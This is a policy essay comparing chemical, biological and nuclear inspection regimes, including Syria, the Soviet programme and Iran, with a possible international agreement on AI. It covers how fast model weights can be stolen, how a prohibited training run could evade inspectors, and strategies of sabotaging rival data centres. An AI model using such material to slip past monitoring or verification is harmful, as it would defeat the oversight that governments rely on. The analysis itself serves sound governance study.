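Even less is known about the allegations in Sudan. The US government said in May 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. The OPCW would need a well-supported request from a member to investigate, and no member has made one yet.

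Money has become another constraint. Most of the OPCW's work in Syria depends on voluntary contributions, because its members decided not to fund it from the regular budget. In September 2026, the American delegate told the Security Council that a special fund already covered the expected costs of the OPCW's missions for 2026 and 2027, and urged other countries to support Syria's own teams. The following month, Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reported that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The special fund may allow the OPCW's inspectors to continue for now, but the Syrian teams who clear mines and secure the sites are more exposed to funding cuts, since the OPCW said in 2025 that Syria lacked the means to do this alone.

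### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons that spread disease or use toxins from living things. It gave members nine months to destroy any they had, but it created no agency to check that they did. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents. Around the time it signed, it was building a large new biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected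 a weapons plant, but no outsider had the right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible for years.

Insiders revealed the secret programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That same year, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated an inspection system for the treaty. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

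Inspections may explain the difference between the records of the CWC and the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors have verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons under the CWC, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable achievement. When Syria submitted a false declaration under the CWC, specialists were already employed to check it against the evidence, and they reported gaps within about a year. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before anyone outside had a detailed account of it.

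But the CWC and the Biological Weapons Convention differ in more than their inspections. Governments negotiated the CWC as the Cold War was ending, when the two largest owners of chemical weapons already wanted to get rid of them. Chemical arsenals are also easier to inspect than biological ones. An army needs many tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, and it has to store the agent somewhere and destroy it in special plants. A government with a biological weapons programme can burn its entire stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a few vials in a freezer, using the same kind of equipment that makes vaccines.

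A visit in January 1991 partly tested what inspectors might have achieved. After Pasechnik's defection, a joint British and American team went to four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian research. Their hosts denied everything, and the team left more suspicious but without proof, much as the OPCW would later leave Syria. Russia also kept its Novichok work secret under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though that treaty did have inspectors.

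Wasil and colleagues inferred from the Soviet case that an AI agreement would need verification. The wider record supports this but also shows the limits of verification. Inspectors have been very good at confirming that governments destroyed what they declared. They have also raised well-founded doubts about what governments kept back, which gives other countries grounds to act. But they have not been able to find a determined government's hidden weapons without its cooperation. A hidden AI model would be even harder to find, because a developer could copy the weights, which take up even less room than a vial, before deleting the original under supervision.

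## What happens when a state is caught breaking the rules?

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can do much to punish a state that breaks the rules. They can publish what their inspectors found and withdraw some privileges of membership. Anything harsher depends on the UN Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto, or on governments acting on their own. Iran has faced almost every kind of penalty. The UN imposed sanctions, lifted them under a deal and later restored them. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know where Iran's most dangerous uranium was.

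### From a finding to a penalty

In the nuclear regime, inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors. The Board then votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The agency's statute requires the Board to report a violation to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board can also cut off technical help and ask member states to suspend the violator's membership rights, though neither would matter much to a government that wanted a bomb.

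Security Council sanctions bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto to debate it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026), but the Assembly cannot override the veto.

The chemical regime has a further step that no single country can block. Once the OPCW's attribution team identifies who carried out an attack, the Executive Council can tell the responsible state to remedy the situation by a deadline. If the state does not, the full membership can suspend its rights by a two-thirds majority of those voting. In especially grave cases, the members must also bring the matter to the UN.

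Syria, for example, ignored the OPCW Executive Council's 90-day deadline in 2020. In April 2021 the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote in the OPCW, stand for the Executive Council and hold office there. The suspension came four years after the attacks and had very little effect on Bashar al-Assad's government. The Convention forbids expelling a member, which is sensible because a state outside the treaty would no longer have to admit inspectors. Russia protected Syria from stronger action in the UN Security Council.

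### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. Iran had not necessarily broken the rules by keeping the unfinished enrichment plant secret, because at the time it had to send the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors later found that Iran had imported uranium and experimented with enriching it for years without declaring either.

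The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and it reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had suspended enrichment and was voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol. When those talks failed, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching. Iran refused, and the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2010, with Russia and China voting in favor. Iran kept building centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

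Iran and six other countries, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. For ten years, it would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. These limits increased the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the other countries lifted sanctions.

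The negotiators also ensured that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the Council would have 30 days to pass a resolution *keeping* the sanctions lifted. Without such a resolution, the old sanctions would return, so a permanent member could bring them back by vetoing it.

The deal gave Iran no comparable remedy against the other side. Donald Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited exactly a year before it began to abandon its commitments one at a time, and by 23 February 2021 it had stopped implementing all of them, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the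 monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal. Inspectors could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making, and the agency says it will never be able to reconstruct that record.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

The Board eventually acted on a violation much older than the dispute over the deal. Inspectors had detected uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, and in June 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran denies ever having sought a bomb.

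On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June but had to cancel because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined in on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. Israel had plainly prepared its strikes well before the Board voted, so they were not simply a response to the finding.

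No inspector has ever visited the Isfahan plant. The IAEA "does not know" its exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels that the attackers also bombed. The agency would probably have known more if Iran had followed a newer reporting rule that it accepted in 2003, which requires governments to send design information as soon as they decide to build a plant. Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021, which the IAEA maintains it had no right to do on its own.

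The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg, of which 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 60% material. Weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90%, but most of the work of enrichment is already done by 60%. The number of bombs this could supply follows from the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235:

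440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, and 265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This agrees with Grossi's statement that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it decided to. The 440.9 kg is an estimate for the day the bombing started, though news reports often describe it as what Iran has now. Nobody outside Iran can say how much survived or where it is. On the day the bombing started, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any material it moved.

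Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025, and the two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections would resume. By 11 November inspectors had made 11 visits, all to sites the attacks had not damaged, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 20 November the Board demanded information about the missing stockpile in a resolution, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

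The special voting rule in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked as its designers intended. Britain, France and Germany invoked it in August 2025, and UN sanctions on Iran returned in late September over Russian and Chinese objections. The three countries' power to invoke the rule was due to expire on 18 October, along with the resolution behind the deal.

### War, referral and veto in 2026

In early February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. Inspectors asked to go in. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records Iran's reply that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva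 on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting some nuclear sites. Inspections stopped, and inspectors have since been able to return only to the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It voted 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight countries abstaining, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

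On 17 September, China and Russia vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts that monitored the restored sanctions, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it. Russia's delegation said the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when the 2015 resolution expired, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The negotiators of the 2015 deal had protected the sanctions from a veto, but keeping the panel required an ordinary vote, which China and Russia could block. China told the General Assembly that the real causes of the impasse were the American withdrawal from the deal and two rounds of strikes during negotiations.

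The Security Council held a meeting on Iran on 27 October, where Grossi asked for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral that led to the meeting as largely symbolic because of the vetoes.

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. At an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by then it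 had not verified Iran's for 17 months.

Iran's foreign ministry argues that what the Board calls non-compliance is a result of the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before they began and which concerned failures going back to 2019. They more plausibly explain what happened afterwards. Iran had let inspectors into its main enrichment plants until 11 June 2025, and Grossi reminded the Board that the agency's members had condemned any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law. But he has also insisted that Iran's agreement does not allow suspension under any circumstances. If it did, any state expecting an attack could turn inspectors away just when other governments most needed to know what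 it had.

### Warning time and response time

Inspectors can help prevent a violation only if they discover it early enough for someone to stop it. Put as a sum:

warning time = time the violator needs to finish − time inspectors need to notice

Inspection cannot prevent anything unless the warning time is longer than the response time, which is how long other governments take to agree on a measure and make it work.

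The 2015 deal was built around this calculation. If Iran needed a year to make enough uranium for a bomb and inspectors took a month to notice, other governments would have 11 months to respond. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could produce a first bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in probably less than a week. A monthly check would have been too slow even if it had worked perfectly. In practice, inspectors came more often, and Iran would still have needed months to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. But by then the uranium could have been in a workshop nobody knew about.

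The responses took much longer. In the first crisis, three and a half years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the referral to the Security Council, and the first sanctions came ten months after that. The second referral took almost 15 months and has produced no new penalty. Of the measures governments tried, only military force could have taken effect within a week, and only because Israel and the United States had already prepared for it. When a state gets very close to a weapon, its opponents may feel they must either attack early or accept that they can't stop it.

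With AI, the times vary enormously from one route to another. Take the model described earlier, with 500 billion parameters and a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. A cluster of 20,000 would take:

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days

The finished model can be copied quickly. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, which a connection carrying ten billion bits a second would transfer in about 13 minutes.

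| Route | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Produce uranium for one bomb under the limits of the 2015 deal | A year |
| Produce uranium for one bomb from Iran's stocks in May 2025 | Probably less than a week |
| Build a very large data centre | Four months to several years |
| Train the example model on 20,000 chips | 87 days |
| Train the example model on 100,000 chips | 17 days |
| Copy the example model's weights over a fast connection | 13 minutes |

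(The four months is for the first phase of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which the company says it built in 122 days in 2024. It reused an existing factory building.)

These figures leave out the many smaller experiments a developer has to run before the main training run, and the time a thief needs to break into the company's network, which could be months. Still, the table suggests that warning of a prohibited training run would have to come while the developer was gathering chips and building the data centre. A government that already had a large data centre for legal purposes could start and finish a prohibited run before the next meeting of the IAEA's Board, which normally meets every few months.

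Stealing a model's weights leaves almost no warning time. It is also harder to notice than a diversion of uranium, because the thief takes a copy and nothing goes missing from the inventory. Companies can slow theft down, much as the 2015 deal slowed Iran by limiting its centrifuges. If the servers holding the example model could send out only a million bits a second, copying the weights would take about 93 days. Limiting network speed would not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive.

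### What Wasil and Brundage conclude for AI

Akash Wasil, who was lead author on the case studies on dual-use technologies, later examined Iran, Syria and Russia in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). He concludes that international inspectors are valuable mainly because they supply trustworthy information. Enforcement depends on the great powers, which can block it, as Russia did for Syria, or abandon an agreement that is working, as the United States did with the Iran deal.

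Wasil doesn't think this makes an AI agreement pointless, because it would not have to last forever. He has in mind a proposal by Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, to confine research on superintelligence to a single secure international laboratory. The agreement would have to stop rival projects only until the laboratory had learned how to build such a system safely. He suggests that the laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do so.

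The Iranian record partly supports the idea of buying time, since Iran is not known to have built a bomb in the 24 years since Natanz was exposed. There is less support for expecting an agreement to last a decade. Iran fully carried out the 2015 deal for a little over three years, and the United States, which had helped draft it, was the first to withdraw. A laboratory that needed ten years of undisturbed work would depend on several American presidents in a row, and on China's leaders, to keep the same policy.

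Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, wrote about Iran while the bombs were falling. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he supports such an agency. He thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts, and that the IAEA largely has both. Hardly anyone outside Iran doubted its main conclusions, and the war happened anyway. An inspectorate can establish what a country is doing, but it cannot settle what others should do about a country that believes breaking the rules will make it safer. (Brundage also thinks the war might not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in place, so he is not arguing that agreements are useless.)

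Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment fairly well, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and even American and Israeli officials seemed to disagree about that. In AI, he expects an agency could track the ten largest data centres but would struggle with the top thousand. It might also miss a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. Such a change could take hours, minutes or even seconds. He admits that nobody knows whether the most dangerous steps will be that quick, and he hopes trusted AI auditors could monitor what human inspectors would be too slow to catch.

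If Brundage is right that the dangerous steps could take seconds, no international body could respond in time, and the response would have to be automatic or already in place. If they take months, something like the existing enforcement system might work, provided that governments agreed on the penalty beforehand. The best precedent for such an agreement is the special voting rule in the Iran deal, under which punishment went ahead unless a country assembled a majority to prevent it. But the rule was possible only because Russia and China accepted it in 2015, when they were on better terms with the West.

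### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal does not rely on the Security Council. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the great powers can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

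"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that a country far ahead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals, and that a country that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore act before either happened. They could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that this threat already exists, because every leading project is vulnerable to some of these attacks. It recommends that governments make the standoff more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that could reassure a nervous rival.

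Sabotage's one real advantage over the treaty route is speed. Attackers who have prepared can act when they have only days of warning, and they do not need anyone's vote. Critics have raised several objections, and Iran's experience is relevant to most of them.

One difficulty is that a government has to know what its rival is doing. Satellites can see a missile silo but not how capable a model is or whether it has started to speed up its own development. Spies might find out, but Hendrycks and his co-authors also want AI companies to protect model weights much better against theft, and the same precautions would make it harder for a rival to check that it has nothing to fear.

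It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the threshold would have to be set early, because progress near the dangerous point might be too fast to catch. An early threshold leaves more time to respond but would prohibit much ordinary commercial work, and governments would be more tempted to cross it.

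Sabotage may not achieve much for long, either. A cyberattack that came to light in 2010, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaced them. Within days of an explosion there in April 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would start enriching uranium to 60%. The threat of attack may have discouraged Iran from taking the final step to a bomb, but it did not stop Iran from moving closer to one. An AI developer could recover faster in one respect, because it can keep copies of its model's weights elsewhere. Destroying a data centre would then take away the chips, which are harder to replace, but leave the model intact.

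The most serious worry is escalation. Israel and the United States attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and even that led to a war that was continuing months later. China and the United States could each answer an attack on a data centre with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this danger to make both sides cautious, as it did in the Cold War, but it could also make the threat of sabotage hard to believe.

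A country that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, spread them out and put them underground, which would make both spying and inspection harder. Hendrycks and his co-authors count on inspections to keep rivals from attacking by mistake, but a government that had already been attacked might refuse them, as Iran has done at its bombed sites since June 2025.

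## Why did states and companies accept these treaties, and would they accept one on AI?

Most governments joined the NPT and the CWC because they gave up little by joining and would have been worse off staying out. The NPT required most members to forgo weapons they did not have, and offered them help with nuclear energy. The CWC banned weapons that the leading armies no longer valued much, and restricted chemical trade with countries that stayed out. A 1946 plan that would have required the United States to hand over its atomic bombs, when no other country had any, failed within six months. AI is gaining military and commercial value, as the bomb was then, so a treaty would probably depend on whether American and Chinese leaders come to fear an uncontrolled system more than they fear each other.

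### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for AI from what followed. A group that included Robert Oppenheimer drafted the American position, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Its members thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own every uranium mine and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain too much by seizing those on its territory if the system collapsed.

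President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had toughened the plan, seeking "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

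Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

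Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several flaws that could each have sunk it. One was the order of the steps. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Inspections were another. Any system open enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. And neither government wanted a deal very much. American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, while Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. (The veto, which Baruch cared about most, hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty the others could respond without the UN's permission.)

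Zaidi and Dafoe draw the hopeful lesson for AI that fear of a technology can turn a radical idea into official policy within months. But much of the support was shallow, and some of it came from people who would accept only a deal that required no sacrifice from the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They suggest that a more equal balance of power might have helped, because equals can more easily find a symmetrical bargain. The United States and China are better placed to do so, because both already have advanced AI industries and could disclose similar things at the same time.

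Other differences make AI harder to govern. Private companies develop it, businesses already use it widely, and no disaster has shown the public what it could do, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little by adding more, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. They also caution that they studied a single episode, which one large shock might have changed.

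### Atoms for Peace and the NPT bargain

The United States also tried secrecy. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. According to a textbook chapter reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, this failed because Soviet spies had already infiltrated the American project and the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb would work.

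In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The proposal led to the IAEA, although the agency never became the large bank of material he had described. Meanwhile, the United States signed its own agreements with dozens of countries, supplying research reactors and fuel in return for inspections and a promise not to use them for weapons.

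More than a decade before the NPT, the programme gave governments a practical reason to let inspectors in. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful use.

The NPT turned this exchange into a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967 because each wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, so Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for more. They obtained the article on disarmament talks and a firmer promise to share technology. Industrial countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage, so the United States and Britain offered to accept inspections at their own civilian plants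 too. The treaty took effect about 25 years after the first bombs, as McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*.

There is some evidence that each half of the bargain mattered. North Korea joined to buy Soviet reactors, which shows that the offer of technology could attract a reluctant government, though not make it sincere. When the treaty's first 25 years ran out in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely as part of a package that included new disarmament principles. The nuclear powers would have had little reason to accept those principles if nobody had cared about the promise to disarm, which many members now think they have broken. But the two governments that wrote the treaty did not have to give up any weapons, and this probably explains their enthusiasm better than anything they offered to others.

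### Why the chemical treaty could ask the same of everyone

The United States at first wanted an exception in the CWC as well. It proposed to keep 2% of its chemical stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Many governments objected to a second treaty that let some countries keep weapons it denied to others. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the demand and promised that, once the treaty was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. Negotiators finished the text in 1992.

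Bush could give up chemical weapons because they had lost much of their military value. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting, and a change of wind can carry gas back to the army that released it. The United States had just defeated Iraq without using chemical weapons, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack. Gas remained effective against people without protection, as its later use in Syria showed, which may be why some weaker or more brutal governments kept it.

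By then, some states had also held back from using gas in war. The military analyst Paul Scharre, in a passage reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, argues that fear of retaliation kept European armies from gassing each other in the Second World War. Japan used gas against China, which had none to use in return. Scharre adds that "no gas" was a simple rule that enemies could follow without negotiating, and that complete bans have generally lasted better than complicated limits on how armies use a weapon.

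The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since April 2000 the same has applied to Schedule 2. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a guarantee about how the buyer will use them. American manufacturers estimated they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not ratify, and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before it took effect, by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than the required two-thirds.

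Chemical companies had by then been involved for years. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, their representatives endorsed a ban and offered to help governments negotiate it. Companies let officials hold trial inspections in working factories and helped shape the rules that protect trade secrets. This cooperation was useful, and the industry gave up little by offering it, since hardly any company earned money from chemical weapons. The ban required some paperwork and an occasional inspection, and it helped to separate ordinary manufacturers from the makers of nerve gas.

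### Would the same incentives work for AI?

Governments gave up nerve gas after they had found better ways to fight. Nobody has found a substitute for AI, which is becoming more valuable both militarily and commercially. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide.

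AI companies also have more to lose than chemical companies had. Inspections that protected their trade secrets might suit them, especially if their competitors were inspected too. But a ban on models above some level of capability would prohibit the product they are spending most of their money to develop. In September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. The chemical industry's support is therefore a better precedent for inspecting AI companies than for stopping them from developing more capable models.

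Trade limits might work better. If the countries that supply advanced chips and cloud computing sold them only to members of an agreement, most governments would have a strong economic reason to join. China would be much harder to pressure this way, since it makes its own chips and has a large domestic market.

Sharing benefits might attract the rest, and nuclear "fuel banks" offer one model. Several countries have supported these banks, which guarantee a supply of reactor fuel so that a country does not need to build an enrichment plant. The IAEA has run one in Kazakhstan since 2019. The AI equivalent would be guaranteed access to powerful models that stay on their developers' servers. Giving away the weights would be closer to Atoms for Peace, because the recipient could modify the model for any purpose. But a company can switch off a hosted model in seconds, while a country with fuel in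 its reactor can run it for a year or more. Governments would therefore want strong guarantees before they relied on hosted access, and they will need it less as open-weight models become more capable.

### The game between the United States and China

These incentives don't settle whether the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would restrain themselves. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. This conclusion depends on what each country expects to gain from winning the AI race and to lose in a catastrophe.

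*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this, using a model of two countries racing to build superintelligence. A country that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. A country that safely comes second gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses C. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing to make the technology safe carries none.

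The table uses these quantities in a simpler game in which the two countries are equally capable. A country racing alone always wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. The numbers are for a race in which the winner takes everything (W = 1).

| What happens | Payoff to one country | If C = 1 | If C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 1 − W/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.10 |
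| Both race | 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C | −0.15 | −0.75 |

If a catastrophe would be only as bad as victory would be good (C = 1), each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Each then ends up with 0.28, but would have had 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the RAND report's title. Abraham and colleagues use a similar game, in which two identical countries choose simultaneously, and find that the countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first seem larger than the risks.

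If a catastrophe would be five times as bad (C = 5), each country does better by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and think it describes the race to superintelligence. An essay in Fortune (2026) makes the same point with the "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

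In this simple game, the change comes when C passes about 2.3. Human extinction would surely be worse than that, so anyone who takes a 15% risk of it seriously should agree with Martin and Kelly. But leaders may think the risk is lower. If they put it at 5%, C has to exceed 9 before a pause makes sense, even when the other side is certain to pause too.

Roussel and colleagues point to signs that people increasingly fear a catastrophe, including a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and commissioned polling on it.) By September 2026, the concern had reached governments. AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around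 AI and Stability?* (2026), and the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed its place at the top to worries about catastrophic risk. But as recently as July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, who had drafted a treaty, wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that the political will for one did not yet exist.

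### Can each side be confident that the other has stopped?

Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. The game gives a rough estimate of the confidence needed. When C = 5, a country should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival is pausing is above 52%. When C = 3, the threshold is 81%.

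Inspections can supply that confidence, and they can also make cheating less attractive. Suppose that inspectors sometimes catch a secret race early enough for the other country to catch up, so that the cheater gets only the payoff for both racing. Even when C = 1, cheating stops paying if they succeed at least 47% of the time:

0.70 − (0.70 − 0.275) × 0.47 ≈ 0.50

So inspectors could be imperfect, but they would have to be quick, which is hard when a training run may take only weeks. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly say that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their case for restraint depends on this unless leaders fear a catastrophe enough to pause on fairly weak evidence.

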